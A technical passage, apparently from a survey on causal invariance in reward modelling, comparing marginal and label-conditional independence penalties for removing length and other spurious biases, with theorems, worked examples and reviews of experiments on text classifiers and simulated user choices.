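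An additional component, called an adversary, is trained to predict from the second vector which response people preferred. Its error signal changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to prevent that prediction. Two further loss terms limit how much information each vector carries, and another requires that the two vectors together contain enough information to reconstruct the original.

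CausalRM's stated goal is marginal independence, meaning that the score is independent of the second vector without conditioning on the label. The paper justifies this on the principle that a reward should not respond to attributes that don't cause preferences. It does not discuss whether the text or the label came first. Its dialogue experiments used HH-RLHF, where judges read finished text, so the marginal condition is reasonable there. On data like RLCD's, where the intended label affects both quality and length, an ideal reward would violate that condition.

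The training terms also may not enforce this goal, since none of them directly measures dependence between the score and the second vector. Suppose judges favour long responses. If the second vector contains length, the adversary can use it to predict their verdicts, so the encoder has a reason to remove length from that vector, where it is supposed to be. The limit on information in the first vector discourages storing length there, but storing it there helps predict the label. The paper reports that CausalRM's scores on mathematics problems varied little with length, so the method may work better in practice than this reasoning implies. But that result covers only one dataset, and the design doesn't guarantee it.

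### Why a zero penalty does not ensure invariance

Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why a score can meet the correct condition without being invariant. One is that the condition concerns distributions, while invariance concerns each individual text. Suppose Z is 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones, and Q, such as whether the content is good, is 1 or 0 with equal probability regardless of length. Let the score be 1 if exactly one of Q and Z is 1, and 0 otherwise. Half of the short responses and half of the long ones then score 1, so the score is independent of length and the marginal penalty is zero. Yet changing any response from short to long, or from long to short, flips its score.

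This example is extreme, and the Bradley–Terry loss would normally rule it out, because the score ranks good short responses above bad short ones but bad long responses above good long ones. If content quality varies along a single scale with the same distribution at every length, and the reward correctly ranks responses of each length by quality, then equal score distributions imply invariance. A long response at the 90th percentile of quality must score the same as a short response at the 90th percentile, and the same holds at every other percentile.

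Content usually has more than one dimension, though. Suppose accuracy and warmth are independent, and each is present in half of responses. The reward gives a long response 1 if it is accurate and a short response 1 if it is warm, and 0 otherwise. Half of the responses score 1 at each length, so the marginal penalty is again zero. But changing the length changes the score of every response that has only one of the two qualities, which is half of them. If judges value both qualities, this reward also predicts their verdicts better than chance, so the Bradley–Terry loss would not necessarily eliminate it.

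The other reason is that Z can affect the score even when the two are independent. This can happen when some values of Z are missing from the data. For example, if no training response is longer than 500 tokens, the penalty does not constrain the scores of longer ones. Reinforcement learning can then lead the language model to write responses of 800 tokens, a length at which nobody has compared the scores. It can also happen when an omitted common cause affects both Z and the score. If a stronger model writes answers that are both better and longer, a reward that deducts for length can have the same average at every length, because the deduction offsets the better content.

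Observational data alone cannot close this gap. Developers need data that show the same response with a different value of Z.

### Training on rewritten responses

If we had both versions of a response, X(z) and X(z′), we could train on the definition of invariance directly. One way is to label the two versions a tie. With Δ = r(X(z)) − r(X(z′)), the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

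The loss is 0.69 at Δ = 0, 0.81 at Δ = 1 and 1.13 at Δ = 2, so it is smallest when both versions have the same score. This method needs no bins, any constant added to the scores for a prompt cancels, and it does not matter whether the text or the label came first. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that it avoids the gap between the independence condition and invariance, but they note that such pairs of versions are often hard to obtain for text and that models may not generalize well from them.

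Most developers produce the second version with a language model, and imperfect rewrites make the tie label wrong. If shortening an answer also removes a useful caveat, the label trains the reward model to give that caveat no value. If lengthening an answer introduces an error, the label trains the model to ignore the error.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* discusses this problem in two variants of Crome. The first paraphrases an answer and labels the pair a tie, but the paraphrase can change the content, and its changes in style may not resemble those in real data. The second rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style, but the match is imperfect, and some irrelevant attributes also change.

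The main version of Crome creates its ties by placing two existing answers under an unrelated query, which avoids rewriting the answers. This doesn't require listing the irrelevant attributes in advance. An earlier paper, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), also used comparisons that do not depend on the query. But these ties cover only off-topic answers, so a reward that gives a bonus for length only to relevant answers would satisfy all of them and still not be invariant.

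To make Crome's quality edits, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in most experiments) names attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy, then makes an answer better or worse on one of them. A verification step follows. The label causes the text in these edits, whereas the text causes the label in the original pairs from UltraFeedback. An MMD penalty on this mixture would need the marginal version for the original pairs and the label-conditional version for the edits.

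Crome also filters its synthetic pairs. It trains an ordinary reward model on the original data and keeps the pairs that this model ranks wrongly or is unsure about. If the model favours longer answers, the remaining quality edits will tend to be ones where the better answer is shorter. This probably helps to correct the length bias, but the filter selects on text and label together, which can invalidate an independence condition that held before filtering.

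Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used rewriting to correct length bias. They sorted responses into five bins by token count and treated responses in the same bin as equally long. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote responses from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for instance by adding or removing filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, such as by removing details. A classifier checked the 474,000 rewrites that were meant to preserve the meaning and removed only about 1,000, so either the rewrites were very good or the check was lenient.

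Suppose a reference reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. Kim, Oh and Lee shorten A to the length of B and score the pair again. They take a flip to B as evidence that the model had preferred A for its length. They call a pair length-biased if more than half of its rewritten versions flip the preference, which was true of 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). A flip is not conclusive, because if A and B had nearly equal scores, a change of wording alone might have reversed the order. Paraphrases that keep the original length would show how often this happens.

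The training data pairs B with the shortened A and labels B the winner. It also pairs A with a degraded version of equal length and labels A the winner. The first label is the reference model's judgment of finished text, so the text causes the label. In the second pair, the label causes the text, because the degraded version was meant to lose.

Both kinds of pair contain responses of about the same length, which limits what a model can learn from them. Suppose the score is the value of the content plus w points for each step up in length. When two responses have the same length, w cancels from the difference in scores, so the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for every w. Training on such pairs removes the incentive to reward length but does not directly reduce a bonus the model already has. Training on a tie between two versions of different lengths would reduce it, because the loss for that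 tie is smallest at w = 0. Kim, Oh and Lee exclude ties from training and expect repeated exposure to equal-length pairs to gradually weaken the model's response to length. That may happen, but the loss does not guarantee it.

Rewriting can also introduce a new irrelevant attribute, the rewriter's style. GPT-4o-mini wrote the losing response in both kinds of pair just described, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalizing GPT-4o-mini's style. Crome is less exposed to this problem because the edited answer wins if the edit improved it and loses if the edit degraded it. The rewriter's style then doesn't predict which answer wins, provided the two kinds of edit are equally common and similar in style.

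## What invariance buys when the data change

Length helps predict the label in most preference datasets, so a reward that ignores length usually fits its training data somewhat worse than one that uses it. Jiang and Veitch (2022) note in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that, for this reason, the best invariant predictor is unlikely to be the best predictor for any particular dataset. Any advantage of invariance appears on other data, where length and label are related differently. Veitch and colleagues proved two theorems about when classifiers have this advantage. Applying these theorems to preference data is an inference, and the numerical examples that follow are illustrations.

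### Shifts that leave the causes alone

No predictor can withstand every possible change in the data, so Veitch and colleagues consider a limited class of changes. They call two datasets causally compatible if both have the same causal graph and the same share of each label, and differ only in the distribution of the unobserved common cause U, the selection rule S, or both. The way the label and length influence the text, or the way the text influences the label, therefore stays the same.

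Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, illustrate this kind of change with a system that screens retinal photographs for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The disease damages blood vessels in the same way at every clinic, but the lighting varies, and staff at some clinics may be more likely to leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight. The association between brightness and disease then differs between clinics.

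Veitch and colleagues hold the share of each label constant because changing it affects a predictor's loss even when Z and L are unrelated.

### When the best invariant reward stays the best

Theorem 4.2 applies to squared error and cross-entropy, including the Bradley–Terry loss, which is cross-entropy applied to pairs. Under the conditions below, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on every causally compatible dataset. A developer could therefore find the best invariant predictor for such a dataset without any examples from it.

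For both losses, the best prediction from the invariant part V is E[L | V], the average label among texts with the same V. The proof shows that this average is the same in both datasets.

When the label comes first, Bayes' rule gives

P(L | V) ∝ P(V | L) · P(L).

Causal compatibility fixes P(L), and the graph fixes P(V | L) because V is independent of the common cause and the filter given the label. No further assumption is needed.

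When the text causes the label and the association is purely spurious and due to selection alone, essentially the same argument works. The filter changes which responses remain, but within each label the filter is unrelated to V.

Confounding in text-first data is harder. V is independent of the common cause U, but the effect of V on the label might depend on U, and then a new mixture of U changes E[L | V]. Veitch and colleagues rule this out by assuming, in addition to a purely spurious association, that the effects add up:

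L = g(V) + h(U) + noise,

where the noise averages zero at every value of V. Then E[L | V] = g(V) + E[h(U)]. The last term is the same number for every text, and it cannot change between datasets because the average label and the average of g(V) do not.

A label-first example illustrates the theorem. Suppose half of the responses are meant to be good, content matches the intention 80% of the time, and length matches it 90% of the time, independently given the intention. The most accurate predictor follows length and is right 90% of the time, while the best invariant predictor follows content and is right 80% of the time. If a new filter reduces the match between length and intention to 50%, the length predictor's accuracy falls to 50%, while the invariant predictor's stays at 80%.

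In label-first data, the independence condition alone is enough to keep the loss constant. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) shows that if predictions are independent of Z given the label, their distribution depends only on how the predictor behaves within each label and how common each label is. The association between length and the label can then change without affecting the loss, provided that the new data contain no lengths missing from training. Fawkes and Evans proved that a predictor can meet the condition without being even approximately invariant, but this does not affect the loss here.

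The marginal condition gives a weaker guarantee on unfiltered text-first data. A reward that satisfies it without being invariant keeps the same overall score distribution but may become less accurate. For example, the reward that judged long responses by accuracy and short ones by warmth would have the same score distribution in a dataset of mostly long responses, where it would mainly measure accuracy. Theorem 4.2 does not cover such a reward because it applies only to invariant predictors.

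### The worst case, and information that invariance discards

A more cautious developer might want the reward that minimizes the largest loss over all causally compatible datasets. Theorem 4.4 shows that the best invariant predictor does this if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and there is overlap, meaning that every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

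For any predictor that beats the invariant one by using length, the proof constructs a dataset on which that predictor does worse. Its advantage must come from particular combinations of length and label, so a filter can keep mostly examples with the same lengths and the opposite labels. In the example above, the length-following predictor would be only 10% accurate on a dataset in which length matches the intention 10% of the time.

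Ordinary preference data probably meet the overlap condition if length is grouped into broad bins. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured, the longer response won only 56% to 63% of the time, so the data contained many short winners and long losers. The requirement that the association be purely spurious is much more restrictive. If it is not met, an invariant reward may discard information that is useful in every compatible dataset.

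Veitch and colleagues show this with a label-first example where the text has a single feature, equal to 1 only if L and Z are both 1. For instance, a response might contain a worked example only if the writer was told to write a good answer and had enough room. Any response with a worked example is then certain to be chosen, whatever the association between length and label. But length influences whether the worked example appears, so an invariant reward cannot use this feature, and since the text has no other, the reward must be constant.

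If half of the responses are chosen, a constant prediction of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Suppose length and intention are independent coin flips, so a quarter of the responses contain a worked example. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to the correct label for those responses and 50% to the rest has a cross-entropy of 0.52. Its cross-entropy is no higher than the constant's on any compatible dataset.

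In one text-first version, the text consists only of Z and the label equals Z. If Z is response length, judges always choose long responses over short ones. A reward for length then predicts every verdict correctly in every compatible dataset, while an invariant reward does no better than chance.

Jiang and Veitch propose a compromise for data from several sources. They train an invariant predictor and a separate representation of the unstable features, and combine them as

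fᵉ(X) = g(X) + Mᵉ h(X),

where g is the invariant part, h contains the unstable features, and the weights Mᵉ are specific to source e. With a few labeled examples from a new source, one can learn new weights and leave the rest unchanged. Their method applies to label-first data. For a reward model, it would allow the value of length to differ between, say, technical support and creative writing, instead of being zero in both.

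### The share of each label in preference pairs

Theorem 4.2 requires the share of each label to stay the same, and randomly ordering the responses in each pair ensures this. If L is 1 when X₁ wins and a coin flip decides which response is X₁, half of the pairs have L = 1 in every dataset. When responses are labeled individually, half are winners in every dataset, since every pair has one winner and one loser.

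Showing the responses to judges in random order does not guarantee that L is balanced. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the standard assumption that presentation order does not affect the verdict, but a judge who tends to pick the response on the left violates it. If 55% of this judge's winners were on the left and the file keeps the original order, L is unbalanced. Randomly reordering the two responses within each stored pair restores the balance, although the judge's habit still adds noise to the labels.

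Balance matters because, as Wang and Veitch show, essentially only a change in the label shares can increase an invariant predictor's loss in label-first data. The loss on new data is the training loss with each example weighted by Q(L)/P(L), the ratio of the new label share to the old one. If the share of one label rises from 50% to 60%, its examples count 1.2 times as much and the others 0.8 times. For shuffled pairs, the ratio is always 1. A developer who uses the reward to accept or reject single responses loses this protection, because the share of acceptable responses can vary.

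### Filters and new writers

The other requirements are less certain to hold. Causal compatibility allows filters that depend on length and label, such as a rule that drops some of the pairs won by the shorter response, but not filters that also depend on content. The ALMoST filter that kept a pair only if a reward model agreed with the label depended on content, as does Crome's filter.

In label-first data, the process that turns an intended label into text must also stay the same. Changing how RLCD pairs are filtered by length meets this condition. Using a new prompt or a larger model does not, because it changes the content of good and bad responses as well as their length. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward trained on one model's responses is suitable for another's.

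### Confounding and the sigmoid

Additivity fails for the Bradley–Terry model, in which scores add up but win probabilities do not. Suppose two companies' models write equally good answers on average, one of them writes longer ones, and judges can see the names and favor that company. The company is then a common cause of length and verdict. Let the content of X₁ be 1 point better than that of X₂. If both responses come from the same company, X₁ wins with probability

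σ(1) = 0.73.

If they come from different companies, the name adds 2 points to the lead of X₁ or subtracts 2, with equal chance. X₁ then wins with probability

½ σ(3) + ½ σ(−1) = ½ (0.95 + 0.27) = 0.61.

So the best invariant prediction for the same content is 0.61 in one dataset and 0.73 in the other, although only the mixture of companies has changed. The 0.61 corresponds to a score difference of 0.45 instead of 1. If the name had raised or lowered the probability by a fixed 0.2, the average would have remained 0.73. An additive model like this can hold only for small effects, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

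Medical statisticians know this problem as non-collapsibility. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), a treatment adds 1 inside a sigmoid for every patient, yet its population-level effect moves toward 0 as another patient characteristic becomes more influential. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) reports simulations of 100 datasets of 10,000 people. The estimated odds ratio rose over time as the population changed, even though the treatment's coefficient was always 1. When the outcome was a continuous measurement with additive effects, the estimates remained stable. Numerical ratings of responses may therefore suit the theorem better than verdicts on pairs, if hidden influences on the ratings are additive.

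The theorem's failure has milder consequences for reward models than it might suggest. In the example with two companies, a larger lead in content always means a higher win rate, so the order of the responses is correct. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair is equally likely to be compared, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others, which also gives the correct order here. Best-of-N sampling would choose the same response, but the result of reinforcement learning would change because it weighs the size of the reward against the penalty for drifting from the original model.

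The scores are also distorted in a way that depends on which pairs the judges compared. If A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1, the win rates correspond to leads of 0.45 each, which add up to 0.90, but A's win rate over C corresponds to a lead of 1.05, so no set of scores fits all three win rates.

A hidden factor that changes which content people prefer is a more serious problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot trained on feedback from mostly high-income customers. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to provide less of it. If most new users had low incomes, the average preference could reverse, and a reward that ignored length perfectly would still rank the answers wrongly for them. Veitch and colleagues give interactions of this kind as the reason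 for their additivity assumption, and Wang and Veitch conclude that without such an assumption there may be no fixed predictor that is stable across confounded text-first datasets.

### Judges who really do prefer long answers

In Wang and colleagues' graph, the arrow from Z to L represents the judges' preference for long answers. Theorem 4.2 does not cover removing this preference, because the arrow is a causal mechanism and causal compatibility keeps mechanisms fixed. Wang and Veitch exclude the case by definition, since their spurious factors cannot cause the label. If the same people judge future responses, they will still prefer long ones.

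Suppose one response in every pair is longer, judges give it 2 extra points, and better content is worth 1 point and is equally likely to be in the longer or the shorter response. A reward that includes the length bonus agrees with 84% of the verdicts, while a reward for content alone agrees with only 61%. If the judges were indifferent to length, the content reward would agree with 73% of verdicts, and the reward with the bonus would agree with 50%, because it would always pick the longer response.

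Which reward is better depends on whose verdicts count. A developer may reasonably think that judges overrate length because they read quickly, or that users will find long answers tiresome. Acting on either view is a decision about what the reward should measure, and the developer needs to defend it as such. The theorem does not support it, and high accuracy on held-out verdicts from the same judges would even be evidence against it.

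| What changes between the datasets | Does Theorem 4.2 apply? |
|---|---|
| Label-first data: a filter on length and label | Yes |
| Label-first data: the writing model or its prompts | No, because the intended verdict now affects content differently |
| Text-first data: a filter on length and label, with judges indifferent to length | Yes |
| Text-first data: the mixture of a hidden common cause | Only if its effect on the win probability is additive |
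| Text-first data: judges stop favoring long answers | No, because the labeling rule has changed |

### What happens when the texts themselves drift

The table omits the most important change for a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the language model's responses change steadily in content as well as length. This changes the distribution of V, which causal compatibility keeps fixed in unfiltered text-first data.

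The principle of independent causal mechanisms is Jin and colleagues' name for the assumption behind causal and anticausal learning, that a cause and the process that acts on it share no information. If the text causes the label, the judge's labeling rule P(L | X) should therefore stay the same when the texts come from a new source. If the label causes the text, the stable parts are P(L) and P(X | L), and P(L | X), which is calculated from both, may change whenever either does.

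For a reward model trained on judged text, this means that the rule it has to learn stays the same as the language model's outputs change. The reward model can still be wrong about the new texts, because it learned the rule from different ones, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward texts that the reward model overrates. But verdicts on the new texts are evidence about the same rule, so a developer can add them to the old verdicts.

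With label-first data, the reward is the log ratio of a text's probabilities under two prompts or two writers. Suppose a model includes a caveat in 30% of its responses to the positive prompt and 10% of its responses to the negative one. Taken by itself, a caveat adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the reward. If a later version of the model includes a caveat in 20% of its responses to either prompt, a caveat adds nothing. Pooling the two datasets would average two different rules. Neither rule would necessarily apply to responses from the language model being trained, since neither prompt produced them.

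The principle is an idealization even for judged text. Jin and colleagues mention a teacher who tailors questions to students they know, so the questions contain information about the answers. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, because the language model's responses come to reflect the judges' preferences through the reward model. Judges may also raise their standards after reading better responses.

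### Evidence from published results

Jin and colleagues tested the principle's predictions for two techniques. Semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabeled texts to the labeled ones, should help mainly when the label causes the text. Domain adaptation, which in their study meant training a model on many labeled examples from one source and adapting it to another with a few new labeled examples, should work better when the text causes the label.

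The first controlled experiment used English sentences and a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Adding noise to one side of each dataset made that side the effect. BLEU measured quality by scoring overlap with a reference text from 0 to 100. Unlabelled data raised BLEU by 1.84 and 4.05 points in the two datasets when models predicted the effect from the cause, and by about 38 points in both when they predicted the cause from the effect. The anticausal models also started much lower, at about 8 points compared with 17 to 19, so they had more room to improve.

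Their survey of published results covers domain adaptation as well as semi-supervised learning.

| Technique | Text first: results | Average gain (standard deviation) | Label first: results | Average gain (standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 55 | 0.04 (4.23) | 50 | 1.70 (2.05) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 22 | 5.18 (6.57) | 11 | 1.26 (1.79) | 0.023 |

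Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The results come from different tasks and methods, so the groups differ in many ways besides causal direction. Several results probably share a task or a research team, in which case they are not independent.

The domain adaptation figures are also an indirect test of the principle, because they measure how much adaptation improves a model, not whether the labeling rule stays the same. A model that had learned a stable rule perfectly would not improve with adaptation. A large gain shows that the old data were a useful starting point, which is consistent with a stable rule but does not establish one.

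If the pattern carries over to reward models, developers who use human or AI judges should spend their budget on new verdicts as the language model's responses change, and expect little from unlabelled responses. The rule isn't absolute, because reward models are usually built from language models that have already learned a great deal from unlabelled text. The prediction concerns additional responses, which show what the language model writes but not how judges react to it.

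Unlabelled responses should be more useful in the label-first case, where a pool of texts mixes good and bad ones and may show how the two groups differ. But developers rarely need them there, because generating a label-first pair also produces its label. A trained language model's own responses are a doubtful source of unlabelled data in either case. They reflect the reward model used in training, including its mistakes, so a new reward model that learned from them could favor longer responses even though the judges never did.

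## Tests on text classifiers and simulated user choices

Veitch and colleagues first tested the matching claim on classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict a label from a text, adding either the marginal or the label-conditional penalty at a range of strengths. They measured how much predictions changed when they altered only Z, and how accurate predictions stayed when the association between Z and the label changed. In these tests, the score r is the classifier's predicted probability.

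### Altered words in product reviews

The first test used the first twenty tokens of each of 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry, with L set to 1 if the reviewer gave four or five stars. A coin flip set Z for each review and determined whether very common words such as "the" received the suffix "xxxxx" or "yyyyy". The suffix means nothing, and swapping it yields exactly the text that the other coin flip would have produced. Such an exact swap is almost never possible when Z is length.

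The coin flip Z is unrelated to the rating, so Veitch and colleagues resampled the reviews until Z equaled the label L in only 30% of them, with half of the labels positive. A model could then predict the label correctly 70% of the time from the suffix alone. They treat these data as label-first because a reviewer writes the text to explain the rating. They therefore expected the conditional penalty to work better.

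Swapping the suffix flipped the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews under the best conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal one, or roughly 50 and 100 of the 3,699 test reviews. A strong marginal penalty also made predictions less sensitive to the suffix, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews. Reviews with one suffix are positive 30% of the time and reviews with the other 70% of the time, so a model that predicts positive equally often for both groups must make mistakes.

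### Helpfulness votes and clothing tags

The next two datasets used real sentiment as the irrelevant attribute. Z was 1 for reviews with four or five stars and 0 for reviews with one or two. In the text-first dataset, the label was whether other shoppers had voted the review helpful, since they read the text before voting. In the label-first dataset, the label was whether the product carried the category tag "Clothing". (Strictly, the product determines both the tag and the text, but a different product would have led to a different review, and editing the review would not change the tag.)

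Veitch and colleagues created the associations differently in the two datasets. For the tags, they randomly subsampled reviews so that 30% of the positive ones and 70% of the negative ones were about clothing. For helpfulness, they set separate vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews so that the same percentages counted as helpful. A positive review therefore needed more votes than a negative one to be labeled helpful.

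They call this confounding, but the threshold lets sentiment influence the label directly, much as a judge's taste for length does in the graph of Wang and colleagues. This makes the test on helpfulness data the closest of these tests to training a reward model on biased verdicts. It is not a pure example, because they also dropped some reviews with no votes to reach the target rates, which filters on the outcome.

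The sensitivity test swapped adjectives from a list of positive words with ones from a list of negative words. The penalty that matched the causal structure reduced the change in predicted probability on both datasets. On the clothing data, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to sentiment.

That result fits the earlier worked example in which the wrong test led an analyst to add a length penalty to an ideal reward. Negative reviews are more often about clothing than positive ones, and a model can cancel that difference by raising the probability of "clothing" whenever it detects positive words.

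### Accuracy when the association changes

For the second question, they built test sets in which the share of matching labels, P(L = Z), ranged upward from the training value of 0.3. Half of the labels in every test set were positive. A classifier that relied only on sentiment would be right 70% of the time when P(L = Z) is 0.3 and 20% when it is 0.8.

Models without a penalty lost accuracy steeply as the association reversed, and on the helpfulness data they did worse than chance at 0.8. Models with a strong enough matching penalty lost a little accuracy on data like the training set but kept much more of it on other data.

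The marginal penalty helped in the helpfulness tests, although Theorem 4.2 does not guarantee this. The vote threshold differs between test sets, so the same review with the same votes can be "helpful" in one and "unhelpful" in another. This is a change in the labeling rule, as when judges stop favoring long answers.

### Sentences written to fit a label

In the third dataset, MNLI, the association arose without intervention by the experimenters. Each example has two sentences, and the label is whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Annotators received the first sentence and a label, then wrote a second sentence to fit the label. When the label was "contradiction", they often used a word such as "not", so a model can guess the label from negation alone. Z is whether the text contains one of a few negation words.

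Of these classifier datasets, MNLI is the most similar to RLCD, where an instruction to write a good or a bad answer also affects the answer's length. Veitch and colleagues divided the examples into six groups by label and negation and measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did no better than no penalty. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every example, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

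### Direction and the source of the association

These results agree with the theorem, but they do not isolate the effect of causal direction. The text-first dataset had a threshold that depended on Z, and the label-first clothing dataset had a filter. The conditional penalty is also the right one for filtered text-first data if the association is purely spurious. The clothing result and the earlier suffix result therefore support the conditional penalty for filtered data as much as for label-first data.

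Kaur and colleagues ran the complementary test, keeping the causal direction fixed and varying the source of the association. Each synthetic input had two numbers. The first was stable, and the interval it fell in determined the label, apart from noise or the influence of a hidden cause. The second was the irrelevant attribute. In one dataset, the label determined the attribute, and the two matched with a probability of 90% or 100% in training and never at test time. In another, a hidden variable influenced both, and in a third, a filter kept only certain combinations of the two. They trained a small network on each dataset with either a marginal or a label-conditional penalty, computed within each data source.

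The conditional penalty gave better test accuracy when the label influenced the attribute or a filter linked the two, while the marginal penalty did better when the hidden variable linked them. Training and test accuracy were also closer under the correct penalty.

The choice of penalty also affected how much tuning a model needed. On the toy photographs, where the label influenced the lighting, accuracy hardly changed under the correct condition as the penalty weight rose from 1 to 100, but fell below 40% under a condition that ignored the label. A developer who sees accuracy fall sharply at high weights might conclude that the penalty is too strong, when the actual problem is that it enforces the wrong condition.

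In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues derive the conditions for the reverse direction, in which the label causes the stable feature. The conditional penalty is then correct for all three sources of association. Compared with the original direction, the correct penalty differs only when a hidden common cause produces the association. Neither set of conditions covers a judge who prefers longer text, because the attributes in their graphs never influence the label. They ran no experiments on the reversed graphs. The cleanest test of direction would apply both penalties to a text-first and a label-first dataset with the same hidden common cause, but neither group ran it.

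### Choices that follow from a causal belief

A judge's beliefs about what produced a text might matter as well as the order of events. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Feder, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that predict whether a user will choose an item, such as a film or a coat, from its description. The description includes facts about the item, along with material the platform selected, such as a review or a match score. The paper assumes that the user's causal beliefs generate the choices, so the relevant causal graph is the one the user believes.

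In their example, a shopper considers a coat that looks vintage but does not know when it was made. She relies on a belief about its age, which may depend on the shop. Suppose a genuine coat is worth 1 to her and a knockoff −1. If she thinks that 70% of such coats are genuine in one shop and 40% in another, a coat with the same description is worth 0.4 to her in the first shop and −0.2 in the second, so she buys only in the first. Her choices are then associated with the shop even though the description is the same. A model trained on her purchases without the shop as an input may use details of the description in its place, and then fail in a new shop.

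The irrelevant attribute Z in this work is the environment, such as the shop or the year, and L is the choice. A "causal" user believes that an item's value follows from its description, and an "anticausal" user believes that the value produced the description. Proposition 1 states that, if Z and L are confounded, an invariant score must satisfy

r ⟂ Z for causal users, and r ⟂ Z | L for anticausal users.

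Neither condition is generally necessary for the other kind of user. The proof derives the conditions from the users' graphs, as in the theorem of Veitch and colleagues, but with one graph per user instead of one per dataset. A system can therefore choose the penalty without knowing a user's full graph, and users of the same kind get the same penalty.

An annotator who takes a careful tone as a sign that the writer knew the subject thinks like an anticausal user, so Proposition 1 would suggest the conditional penalty for that annotator's verdicts. But the proposition assumes that the data follow the causal graph the user believes in, as though the choice had produced the description. Feder and colleagues note in a footnote that, strictly, the perceived value produces the description and the choice is a function of that value.

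In ordinary preference data, the annotator estimates quality after reading, so the text comes before the label, whatever the annotator believes about the writer. Without filtering, the marginal condition therefore still applies, even if the annotator trusts one company's models more than another's and so reads the same answer differently. Such a belief alone doesn't let the writer's quality affect the label except through the text.

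### Simulated beer drinkers and clothes shoppers

Feder and colleagues' first experiment concerned causal users and used data from RateBeer, a site with 2.9 million reviews of 110,419 beers. They imagined a consumer who sees facts about a beer and one existing review, then decides whether to try it. The consumer's choice was 1 if that review's rating was above the beer's median. They sampled these pairs of facts and reviews so that certain types of beer were fashionable only in some years. For each year from 2006 on, they trained a linear model on earlier years and tested it on that year.

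The performance of the model with the marginal penalty stayed stable when fashions changed sharply, as in 2007 and 2011, while the performance of the models with the conditional penalty and with no penalty dropped sharply. The model with the marginal penalty did not perform best in 2006 and 2008, when tastes resembled those in the training data.

This is weaker support for the matching rule than it seems, because the simulated choice is the rating given by the review's own author. Changing the review changes the choice only because each review comes with its own rating. The same pairs would count as label-first data if they were described as reviews that people wrote to express their opinion of a beer. The experimenters set the causal direction by how they described the consumer, which didn't change the data. They also created the association by selective sampling, whereas Proposition 1 assumes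 confounding. Filtered text-first data may call for the conditional penalty or for neither penalty.

The second experiment used photographs of clothing from a dataset of about 44,000 fashion products and simulated anticausal shoppers. A shopper's choice followed the item's "gender" category (men's or women's clothing) 75% of the time. The experimenters then tinted the photograph red or green so that the color matched the choice with a set probability. They fixed this probability at 0.8 in either the training or the test data (the paper's text and figure caption differ on which) and varied it from 0.1 to 0.8 in the other. A model that relied on color alone would be right 80% of the time when the probability was 0.8 and 10% when it was 0.1.

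The penalty here was CORAL instead of MMD. CORAL compares the covariances of the model's internal features across environments. The version computed within each label gave the best accuracy whenever the training and test probabilities differed. When the association between color and choice flipped, the marginal version and the model without a penalty both failed.

The color comes after the choice, so the data are label-first with respect to the irrelevant attribute. But the shape of the garment comes before the choice and influences it. The synthetic data in which a stable feature determines the label and the label determines the attribute have the same structure, and there the conditional penalty is correct even though the stable feature comes first.

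### Believers and skeptics

The last main experiment compared two kinds of anticausal user. A believer thinks the platform's recommendation follows from the item's attributes, while a skeptic thinks the platform chooses which attributes to show so that they fit the recommendation. According to Proposition 2, two such users can produce identical training data and still need different invariant predictors.

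Feder and colleagues illustrated this with synthetic data. One feature predicts the choice correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Adding an unstable feature raises accuracy to 78% in the training environments and lowers it elsewhere. For the group labeled "believers" the recommendation is also a safe feature, but for "skeptics" it is not. (The graphs they describe for the two groups in this experiment seem to be the reverse of their definitions.)

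| Penalty | Users in the training data | Skeptics: familiar / new environment | Believers: familiar / new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either group, or both | 78.0% / 50.0% | 89.8% / 75.1% |
| Conditional | Skeptics | 71.1% / 75.6% | 74.7% / 75.5% |
| Conditional | Believers | 69.8% / 52.5% | 88.5% / 85.2% |
| Conditional | Both | 70.0% / 64.6% | 78.9% / 78.1% |

With the conditional penalty, accuracy on skeptics in a new environment rose from 50.0% to 75.6%, about what the stable feature alone achieves. The experiment did not include the marginal penalty, so it shows that the conditional penalty helps, but not that it does better than the marginal one. The table is more informative about pooling. A model trained on believers with the correct penalty was nearly at chance for skeptics, and a model trained on both groups was worse for each than a model trained on that group alone.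 Separate models remained better than a pooled one even when 25% of each training group belonged to the other group.

For preference data, this would mean that annotators may still need separate reward models even when the same penalty suits all their verdicts. But all three experiments used choices generated to fit assumed beliefs. The results show how a penalty performs when people choose that way, but they are not evidence that people do, or that a developer could tell a believer from a skeptic from their verdicts.

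### A penalty that works in both directions

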